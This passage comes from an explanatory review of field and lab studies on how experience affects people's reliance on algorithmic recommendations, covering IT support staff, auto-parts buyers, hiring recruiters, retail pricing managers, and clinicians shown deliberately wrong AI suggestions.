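Staff with little experience handed back the harder tickets. Allen and Choudhury couldn't see how long anyone had thought about a ticket before giving it up, so they measured how long colleagues of the same grade took to resolve it. Tickets that the least experienced staff handed back took those colleagues an average of nine minutes longer than tickets that the least experienced staff attempted. There was no difference for the most experienced staff.

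In interviews, the newer staff said they had handed back tickets because they didn't know enough to decide what to do with them. They also thought it would be easier to fix the problem properly by hand than to repair the damage if the tool got it wrong. They might have decided differently if they had known that the top recommendation was right 90% of the time. They under-relied on the tool mainly because they could not check its recommendation and had no general accuracy figure, rather than because they disliked algorithms.

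The veterans recognised the runbooks and usually knew what to do with them. One, who had 13 years of experience, objected that the tool sometimes gave too little information to judge a runbook, so using it would mean "executing the runbook blindly". Others talked about the links between systems, since a change to one server can break software that depends on it. Someone who knows the environment can see more ways for that to happen. These veterans trusted themselves to make the repair cleanly but were less sure about the tool.

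They also talked about who would be answerable for an outage. A senior employee explained that junior staff are trained to match the situation, click and execute, while senior staff have to investigate first and think about what would happen if a key server went down. Allen and Choudhury suggest that this accountability is an important reason experts override models, and that laboratory experiments would tend to miss it. Participants who guess a stranger's weight in an experiment, for example, don't have to explain a wrong answer to the rest of their company.

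Accountability can make overriding sensible even when the model is usually right. Suppose a correct automatic repair saves 30 minutes and a veteran can't tell which recommendations are wrong. In 100 tickets, the tool makes 90 correct repairs, which save 45 hours in total, and 10 mistakes. If each mistake loses more than four and a half hours, the veteran should hand every ticket back. An outage on an important server could easily do more damage than that, although most mistakes would probably do much less. The experiment scored only whether each ticket was resolved, so its results didn't count any outages the veterans might have prevented.

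Allen and Choudhury interpret the veterans' hand-backs as indiscriminate because the tickets they handed back were no harder than the ones they kept. But a ticket that takes longer is not necessarily riskier. Restarting a server may take two minutes and interrupt hundreds of people, while a fiddly problem with one employee's account may take an hour and affect nobody else. The veterans could have been choosing tickets by risk, and the timing data would not have shown it.

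Allen and Choudhury also looked separately at the tickets that people attempted, as a rough way to exclude the effect of aversion. Among these, success with the tool rose steadily with experience. Newer staff did worse even though they had already handed back their harder tickets, which should have made their remaining ones easier. However, people chose which tickets to attempt, and the trend falls just short of statistical significance once the analysis allows for differences between individuals.

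Workers may also override an algorithm to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers combine an algorithm's forecast with their own information. Highly skilled workers know more than the algorithm and should sometimes override it. Low-skilled workers know less and should always follow it, but they override it because following it might reveal that they are low-skilled. None of the interviewees Allen and Choudhury quote mentions this motive, though people might be unlikely to admit to it. Workers with this motive should override less if nobody can see whether they followed the algorithm, whereas workers worried about an outage should override less if somebody else is answerable for it.

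### Weaknesses in the design

The study randomized the order of the tickets but could not randomize experience. The veterans differed from the newer staff in other ways that might matter, including age, although everyone was between 23 and 35. They also had a higher grade. The department's three grades covered 0 to 6, 3 to 10 and 7 to 15 years of experience in this sample, and each grade had its own pool of 40 tickets, so the most and least experienced staff never worked on the same problems.

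Allen and Choudhury give several reasons to think that the ticket pools didn't cause the pattern. The tool was about equally accurate on all three pools. The main comparison is between each person's own results with and without the tool, so harder tickets would distort it only if they affected one way of working more than the other. They also found an inverted U within the middle grade alone, where everybody had the same pool. This is a useful check on the middle of the range, but that grade contained few people from either end, where the explanations about ability and accountability matter most.

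A formula with a squared term can also produce a curve that isn't in the data. To check for this, Allen and Choudhury fitted one straight line to people with less experience and another to people with more. The first sloped up and the second sloped down. They found the same shape with a more flexible machine-learning method. These checks make it unlikely that the formula created the inverted U, but they used the same 153 people, so they can't show whether the pattern would appear in another company.

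The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on results. It comes from comparing different people, and Allen and Choudhury call it exploratory. They also could not tell whether the veterans doubted that the tool had picked the right runbook or that it would carry out the runbook correctly. A clearer display would help with the first doubt, while the second might call for a way to approve each step.

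The tool only matched words, gave no reasons and could not answer questions about how a runbook would affect a linked system. Staff used it for only four hours, but veterans might come to trust a tool after months in which nothing broke, or stop using it after one bad outage.

### Newcomers and veterans in other workplaces

Several studies of customer support contradict Allen and Choudhury's finding of a loss for the least experienced staff. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. The less experienced and less skilled agents benefited most, becoming both faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

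The difference may come from what people had to judge. A new support agent can read a suggested reply, check whether it makes sense and change a sentence before sending it. The new IT staff saw only a label, and choosing it started a series of changes to a computer system. A bad reply is also usually easier to correct than a bad repair.

Newcomers can also rely on AI too much. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent for a data-science task, predicting which employees would leave a company from data that didn't record who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up a measure of leaving from some of the data and then predicted that measure from the same data, so its high accuracy was meaningless. Novices more often delegated the important decisions and had trouble evaluating the result. Experts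 more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, but the people who did this finished less of the task in the 30 minutes allowed. The IT newcomers had the same trouble judging the output as the data-science novices, but they handed the work back, while the novices let the agent carry on. This may be because a finished analysis looks more convincing than a label and nothing breaks when you accept it.

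The finding that veterans gain little is better supported, but aversion does not always explain it. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people with high expertise did about as well with an AI assistant as without it. They were much more accurate than the assistant either way, so they may have had little to gain. People with low expertise improved but never matched the assistant's accuracy, and results for those in the middle were mixed, so this experiment did not produce an inverted U either.

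At the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, using an AI assistant seems to have hurt the performance of the best customer-service agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave some agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customer ratings rose for agents whose earlier ratings were low but fell for the top fifth, and more of the top fifth's customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents handled several chats at once, and when the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from the customer's chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had been working well. They grouped agents by their earlier ratings, and the agents were fairly junior overall, so the result is more about skill than years of experience.

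An inverted U did appear in an earlier experiment on sales training. In *Coaching Sales Agents?*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 429 sales agents to a human coach or to software that analysed their calls and gave feedback. The software improved on human coaching most for middle-ranked agents. Bottom-ranked agents got more feedback than they could absorb, and top-ranked agents were the most averse to getting it from a machine. This resembles the theory of ability and aversion, but the agents were learning from feedback rather than deciding whether to accept an answer, and Luo and colleagues ranked them by sales. In a later experiment, both the bottom and top groups did better when a human manager passed on the software's feedback than with the software or a human coach alone.

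A study of medical chart coders, who turn patients' records into standard codes, comes closest to separating the effects of practice and responsibility. In *Friend or Foe?*, Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023) measured each worker's experience with the specific task separately from their seniority. Workers who had done more of the task benefited more from the AI, while senior workers benefited less than junior ones. The senior workers trusted the AI less, which Wang and colleagues think was probably due to their broader responsibilities. In the Indian company, years of experience brought both practice and responsibility, so a single measure may have combined a helpful effect with a harmful one. If so, a veteran who had done thousands of tickets but was not responsible for the servers might gain the most from the tool.

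*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a Microsoft trial of the company's own AI tool. Bono and Xu recruited 182 freelancers to diagnose sign-in failures and device problems in a simulated organisation, and gave half of them Security Copilot. On the sign-in tasks, accuracy was 57% higher with the tool among people with up to three years of relevant experience and 43% higher among those with more. On the device tasks, the gains were 34% and 16%. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and two broad groups can't show whether gains peak at a middle level of experience. But the more experienced people clearly did gain, unlike the veterans in India. Participants could only read the data, so their mistakes could not have brought down a server.

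## Auto-parts buyers and hiring managers who overrule a prediction

The experiment with IT staff counted resolved tickets, so it couldn't show how overrides affected profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured that effect at an American retailer of replacement car parts, whose buyers decide which parts each store stocks.

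A car model has around 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a store turns over its stock only about once a year. Drivers whose cars won't start rarely wait for a back order, so a store without the right part usually loses the sale. But a part that nobody wants takes up shelf space and ties up money.

The retailer built a model to flag parts that stores should drop. It forecast demand for each part in each store, using data that included sales histories, local car registrations and the weather. Buyers could keep a flagged part if they disagreed, and did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the study from Kushwaha's university, George Mason.

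### Keeping a part in some stores and dropping it in others

To test whether the buyers were right, the retailer randomly chose about 15% of the stores for each part and followed the model there, whatever the buyer had decided. In the other stores it followed the buyer. The same part could then stay on the shelf in one store and come off it in another, so a consistent difference in profit would be due to the decision rather than the part. Simply comparing the parts buyers kept with the parts they dropped would not have been enough, because buyers might have kept parts that would have sold better anyway, and nobody would have known how dropping them would have affected profit.

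The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 parts. Profit was 5.77% lower where the retailer followed the buyers.

The retailer put the cost of holding a part for a year at a quarter of its purchase price. A hypothetical part that costs $40 and brings a gross profit of $30 when it sells would therefore cost $10 a year to hold. Keeping it for a year is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of selling. A buyer who slightly overestimates that chance for thousands of parts across hundreds of stores can lose a lot of money.

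The buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts that had recently come onto the market (the growth stage), but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think this is because a new part has no sales history for the model to learn from, while buyers can ask their suppliers about it. Owners take cars under warranty to dealerships for repairs, and dealerships get their parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see which new parts are in demand before the retailer does. In interviews, Kesavan and Kushwaha learned that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. By the time a part has sold for ten years, most of what a supplier could tell the buyer is probably already in the sales records. The model can also estimate demand separately for every store, which no buyer has time to do.

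The profit figures don't prove this explanation, though it is plausible. The model could only recommend dropping parts, so every override kept a part in stock. If the model recommended dropping too many new parts, a buyer who kept all of them would have raised profit without knowing anything about any particular part.

### Do the changes go against the errors?

A later experiment separates these two possibilities. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a spare-parts chain where an algorithm forecasts demand and uses the forecast to set stock levels. The chain let its buyers change the forecast for some parts but not others. Profit was 4.92% higher on average when buyers could make changes.

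Buyers can improve a forecast in two ways. If the algorithm's forecasts are generally too low, they can raise them all by the same amount, which takes no knowledge of individual parts. Or they can lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low, which they can do reliably only if they know something the algorithm lacks or has failed to use. The second kind of improvement reduces the variance of the errors, meaning how widely they spread around their average:

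Variance of final errors = variance of the algorithm's errors + variance of the buyers' changes + (2 × covariance of the errors and the changes)

The covariance is negative when the changes tend to go in the opposite direction to the errors. Suppose one forecast is 10 units too high and another is 10 too low. A buyer who moves each forecast 6 units toward the true value leaves errors of 4, and the average squared error falls from 100 to 16. A buyer who moves each by 6 in a random direction leaves an error of 4 half the time and 16 the other half, and the average squared error rises to 136. Uninformed changes make forecasts worse on average, so buyers need enough knowledge to make up for the noise they add.

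Kesavan and colleagues calculate that the buyers' changes at this chain added 2,361 to the variance of the errors, but the covariance term removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768. The changes raised forecasts by only 0.32 units on average, so a general upward correction can't explain much of the improvement. This is good evidence that the buyers' changes carried information, though that information could have come from suppliers or from a better reading of data the algorithm already had.

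The next table gives the average squared forecast error for different kinds of parts, adjusted for the number of stores.

| Parts | Algorithm alone | With buyers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin | 2.18 | 2.69 (difference not significant) |

Again, the buyers helped most with new parts, although only 521 of the 17,476 parts were new. About two-thirds of the gain in profit came from the tenth of parts that had earned the most, and the buyers' changes reduced profit for some groups of low-margin parts. The buyers changed the forecasts for roughly four in five established parts, whether the margin was high or low. They don't seem to have been choosing which forecasts to leave alone, but they may have thought harder about the parts that mattered most.

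It isn't clear why buyers raised profit in this experiment and lowered it in the earlier one. One possible reason is that here they supplied only an estimate of demand and the algorithm still worked out how much to stock, whereas in the earlier experiment they overruled the final decision.

In other settings, people who adjust forecasts don't always have useful information. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2024) reports only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Their downward adjustments usually helped, though, especially the large ones. Some adjustments may be reactions to the model's past mistakes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research, including a field study at a multinational retailer, in which managers reacted more strongly to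 errors when the forecasts came from AI.

### Hiring against a test score

A retailer can test an override by putting a part back on the shelf in one store and leaving it off in another, but a firm can't both hire and reject the same applicant. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) therefore had to find another way to tell whether overrides reflected knowledge. They studied 15 firms that hire people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training.

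The firms began giving applicants an online test of their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm compared the answers with those of earlier workers and scored each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the score but let them hire the people they preferred. Different locations introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could estimate its effect. Workers stayed about 25% longer once recruiters had the scores.

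Recruiters also had résumés and interviews, where they might find this trade's equivalent of a broken leg. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a recruiter hires someone with a lower score while someone with a higher score goes unhired. They then calculate:

Exception rate = exceptions made ÷ the most exceptions possible with those applicants and that number of jobs

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 16, which would result from hiring both reds ahead of eight people each. The recruiter's exception rate is therefore 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The actual average was 22%, and some recruiters consistently made more exceptions than others.

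A recruiter might make an exception after learning something important in an interview, or because the applicant shares a hobby. The firm can't see which. In the mathematical model that Hoffman and colleagues use, an applicant's appeal to the recruiter is:

(1 − k) × the applicant's value to the firm + k × anything else that appeals to the recruiter

The weight k runs from 0 to 1. If k is 0, recruiters hire against the score only when their own information outweighs it, so those with better information make more exceptions and get better workers. A higher k also leads to more exceptions, but the hires are worse. Since both knowledge and bias lead to more exceptions, you can't tell from the rate alone which one caused them. But if the recruiters who make the most exceptions get worse hires from similar applicants, knowledge can't be the only reason for the exceptions.

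Recruiters who made more exceptions to the predictions got worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location and adjusted for differences in their applicants. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, the people they hired stayed for about 6% less time. A firm whose recruiters all made few exceptions (at the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose recruiters all made many (at the 90th).

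Some applicants whom recruiters had passed over got a job there in a later month, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare them with the people chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. If recruiters usually had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

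### How much the exceptions can prove

The retail trial randomly assigned whether an override took effect, but the recruiters chose how often to make exceptions, so their circumstances might explain some of the results. For example, Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. They repeated the analysis on only the groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and got similar results. They also found that, at many kinds of location, the scores predicted how long people stayed, so exceptions were probably not a sensible response to a test that worked badly in some places.

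People who get worse results when they override more often may still have valuable information. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the expert who overrode the model in all 21 disagreements corrected eight errors, one more than the selective expert, but finished with nine fewer right answers. A recruiter could likewise be right about a few applicants and make far too many exceptions. The hiring results are a reason to limit exceptions, especially for recruiters who make many. We also can't tell favouritism from honest mistakes in these results, because k covers both.

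Hoffman and colleagues had no data on recruiters' experience, so they couldn't test whether more experienced recruiters made better exceptions. Recruiters may not learn much from experience, because they generally don't supervise the people they hire and rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

### Whose aims an override serves

Recruiters may also have goals other than long stays. A manager at the company that supplied the test told Hoffman and colleagues that recruiters always have targets for filling jobs, such as 20 new workers by 1 March. They often have short-term retention targets too, such as the share of hires who stay 90 days. A recruiter with a deadline might take a yellow applicant who can start on Monday over a green one who can't.

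Hiring managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked this in six firms that recorded output per hour, and found no evidence that exceptions improved it much. That makes a trade-off between speed and retention unlikely, but managers may still have made exceptions because they were under pressure to fill jobs.

Research at an auto-parts retailer gives more direct evidence that managers' overrides depend on whom they have to please. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Jen Choi and three colleagues report that managers overrode a model's stocking recommendations in 48% of decisions about one category of products. About four in five overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. As in the other retail studies, the managers' judgement was more valuable for new products.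 It also helped when demand was volatile.

The managers overrode the model about as often for independent stores as for stores the company owned, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced stock, compared with 7% for company stores. The independent owners worried more about cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy. Managers who went along with them often left out parts that would probably have sold, and may have known that the model was right.

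### Blocking only some overrides

A firm can allow some overrides and block others. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets most prices and managers can lower them. The managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked some of the managers' price changes. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

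The first experiment covered 32,000 products and blocked only the price changes that were likely to do badly, based on the difference between the profit margins predicted for the manager's price and the algorithm's. This raised profit. The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked price changes of every kind. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on overall profit, although the managers' changes that looked most promising by the same measure had raised profit. The algorithm's predictions could therefore help separate good overrides from bad ones, even though managers were partly acting on trends that the algorithm had no data on.

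Zalando later tested algorithmic against manual pricing for its sales campaigns. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports about 6% more profit with the algorithm. This is consistent with the earlier finding that some overrides help, because in the ordinary pricing process managers had changed only about 7% of prices, choosing products where they thought they could improve on the algorithm.

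## Clinicians given wrong AI suggestions, by years of experience

The retailers and employers had to wait months to learn which overrides were mistakes. In a medical experiment, researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis, attach a wrong AI suggestion to some of them and see immediately who follows it. Several groups have done this with clinicians at different stages of their careers, so their results can help show whether experience protects people from a model's mistakes.

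### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating in which higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

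The table combines the accuracy figures with details of the three groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
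| Very experienced | 5 | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway beginners, but in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, he says he was surprised that they also affected highly experienced readers. Experience still seems to have helped here. When the suggestion was right, all three groups did about equally well.

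The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On a measure of how far such suggestions shifted people's ratings, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. They typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, which would give someone with five months of practice little reason to override it.

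The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. A wrong rating also doesn't prove that a radiologist accepted the suggestion, because BI-RADS has several categories and they could have chosen a different wrong one. The figure for very experienced radiologists comes from only five people.

Because the system was simulated, the researchers could decide exactly when it would be wrong. But researchers don't control a real model's mistakes, which may occur on images that people also find hard or on images that any radiologist would get right. Experience would help much more with the second kind.

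The effect of experience also depends on how often the system is wrong. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, as in the main set of 40, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced one. If the radiologists had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, the figures would be about 77% and 80%, and experience would make much less difference. But they might behave differently, because an attentive reader gets some warning from 12 mistakes in 40 cases, and rarer mistakes could be harder to catch.

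The experiment therefore measures what happens once a suggestion is wrong, and provides little evidence on whether AI makes screening worse overall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the evidence of harm comes from small or otherwise limited studies. A Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.0 without, so AI support improved detection overall despite any mistakes it made.

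A pilot study with a real commercial system included unaided readings, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten people read mammograms alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For cancers that the AI did not mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

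False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI had marked something on a healthy mammogram, readers correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, up from 21% without the AI. One possible reason is that a mark gives readers a particular spot to examine and dismiss. When the AI leaves a suspicious shape unmarked, readers may not notice it, and then their years of practice at judging such shapes are of little use.

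### Seeing more in the case

Experienced clinicians might resist wrong suggestions because they notice more in the case, trust the AI less, or hold more firmly to their first judgment. All three would help when the AI is wrong, so telling them apart requires looking at how clinicians respond when it is right. A doctor who notices more can reject a bad suggestion and still accept a good one, while a doctor who distrusts the AI or rarely changes their mind will tend to reject both.

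Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a different order with made-up AI suggestions, which were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

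| Clinical experience | Participants | Correct on the 18 images with right advice, before and after seeing it | Correct on the 3 images with wrong advice, before and after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", but the table shows that these doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. The claim seems to rest on an index of automation bias, which divides the number of right answers people gave up after seeing wrong advice by the number they kept. Participants overall gave up 174 and kept 148, for an index of about 1.2. Among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, the index was 0.9, which is below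 1 but still means they gave up about nine right answers for every ten they kept. Students gave up about 14 for every ten.

Wrong advice therefore had less effect on more experienced clinicians, but it still had some. On images where the AI was wrong, the most experienced doctors scored much higher than the students after seeing the advice, mainly because they had already scored much higher before seeing it. They also gained at least as much from right advice as the students did, and were less likely than any other group to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Their advantage seems to come more from better knowledge of eardrums than from distrust of AI.

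The result is uncertain because it depends on three images that were harder than the rest even without advice. Hedman and colleagues also measured experience as years of clinical work in general, and a doctor can work for years without looking carefully at many ears.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* supports the same conclusion, using a real model. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers X-ray examinations of hands and arms, and asked whether anything was abnormal. Participants first answered without AI help, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, and finally saw its answer with a confidence percentage. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

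After seeing the model's verdict, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3% of the time. When the model was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, its feedback raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers' by 14.7. The qualified radiographers changed their minds less often but gained slightly more from good advice, so they seem to have been better at judging when to change. The students had been right only about half the time on their own, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so they had little basis for judging the model's feedback.

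The qualified radiographers also trusted the model somewhat less, which may have helped them reject its wrong suggestions. But distrust alone should also have made them benefit less from its correct ones. The differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant, so this study is best treated as supporting evidence for the ear-infection results.

If knowledge of the case protects clinicians from wrong advice, the right kind of knowledge should matter more than years in medicine. An earlier pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), fits this idea. In it, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it, and those who knew some dermatology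 were better at rejecting it. Such knowledge may also need upkeep, since one study that Sánchez reviews found that endoscopists detected fewer growths unaided after using AI routinely.

### An unfamiliar disease

Another test of the importance of case knowledge comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in which Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and an experimental drug for it, so physicians had no case knowledge to draw on. In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years of experience saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

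The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

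In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. 70% of patients recovered whether they received it or not, so the correct rating was now zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, so they believed the false labels and thought the drug worked.

The participants got quick, clear feedback on every patient, but their own decisions limited what they could learn from it. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how the group would have done without the drug. Like the physician who spread typhoid while predicting it, they were learning from results that their beliefs had helped to produce.

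Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, so medical experience seems to have offered little protection when it gave no information about the case. In the first experiment, physicians' general attitudes to AI and their views of this AI's reliability also made no detectable difference to which patients they treated.

The physicians can reasonably be defended, because they knew nothing about the disease and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. They may also have assumed that somebody had already tested the AI. That could justify following the labels at first, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings at the end, when they had seen 60 outcomes. Real patients also have histories and symptoms, which might have given an experienced doctor reason to doubt the labels.

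### Keeping a first answer, right or wrong

Experienced people sometimes resist bad advice because they resist advice in general. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They gave 21 clinicians four real children's cases each and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. In two of the four cases, software underlined sentences that seemed to match the diagnostic criteria and suggested whether the child had autism.

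When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training made the right decision in four of six cases, and those still in training in none of four. When the software was right, the trainees did better, making the right decision in 11 of 16 cases compared with 9 of 16 for the trained clinicians. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as useful scepticism that could sometimes become excessive.

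These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. When the software's suggestions were right, the two groups differed by only two decisions. The study also compared clinicians by whether they had finished training, not by years of experience. In one case, the researchers accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, although they had meant to remove every mention of the diagnosis from the records. The software suggested that the child did not have autism. Four of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion made the wrong decision, compared with three of the six who did not see it.

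A much larger experiment shows the harm of resisting AI advice more clearly. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", and could change each rating after seeing the AI's. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five randomly chosen photographs.

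The dermatologists mostly kept their original answers. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. The scoring slightly understates how much they responded to the AI, because someone could move towards its rating without moving far enough to be counted as correct. Even so, they moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice on average, well below the usual third.

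Dermatologists with more experience trusted and relied on the AI less. They were better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, but worse at correcting their wrong answers when it was right. They were no more accurate than their less experienced colleagues before or after seeing the advice, so experience can't have changed how they used it mainly by helping them see more in the photographs.

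The remaining explanations, distrust and firmness, are harder to separate. In the statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for part of the link between experience and reliance. Firmness could explain some of the rest, because more experienced dermatologists also tended to be more confident in their first answers, and confident people were more likely to keep a right answer. A cleaner test would give some dermatologists the same advice from a human colleague. They might discount that too, as the national-security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues did.

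*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the dermatologists' answers alongside those of 244 non-experts who had judged the period of artworks. Before seeing any advice, both groups were right about 51% of the time on the cases where the AI would be wrong. After they saw the wrong advice, accuracy fell to 43.9% among the dermatologists and 34.0% among the art judges. But right advice corrected about 31% of the art judges' mistakes, three times the rate among dermatologists. The tasks and the people were different, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

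The advice barely helped the dermatologists, raising their accuracy from about 64% to 65%. Over 5,352 decisions, right advice led them to correct 139 mistakes, but wrong advice led them to make 82 new ones. Including a few changes in other directions, the net gain was 54 right answers. If they had always accepted the AI's verdict, they would have been right 79% of the time.

If the dermatologists had responded to advice as the art judges did, they would have corrected about 424 mistakes and made about 190 new ones, for a net gain of roughly 234, even though wrong advice would have misled them more than twice as often as it did. Their resistance to advice greatly reduced their net gain because the AI had far more chances to help than to harm. It was right on 1,384 occasions when they were wrong, and wrong on only 569 occasions when they were right. Their approach would have produced better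 results than the art judges' only if a less accurate AI or more accurate dermatologists had made those two numbers roughly equal.

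## Radiologists who must judge an AI they cannot question

Experiments like the one with dermatologists record which answers clinicians change, but not what they do between seeing the AI's output and deciding. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how radiologists used AI in their daily work at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses.

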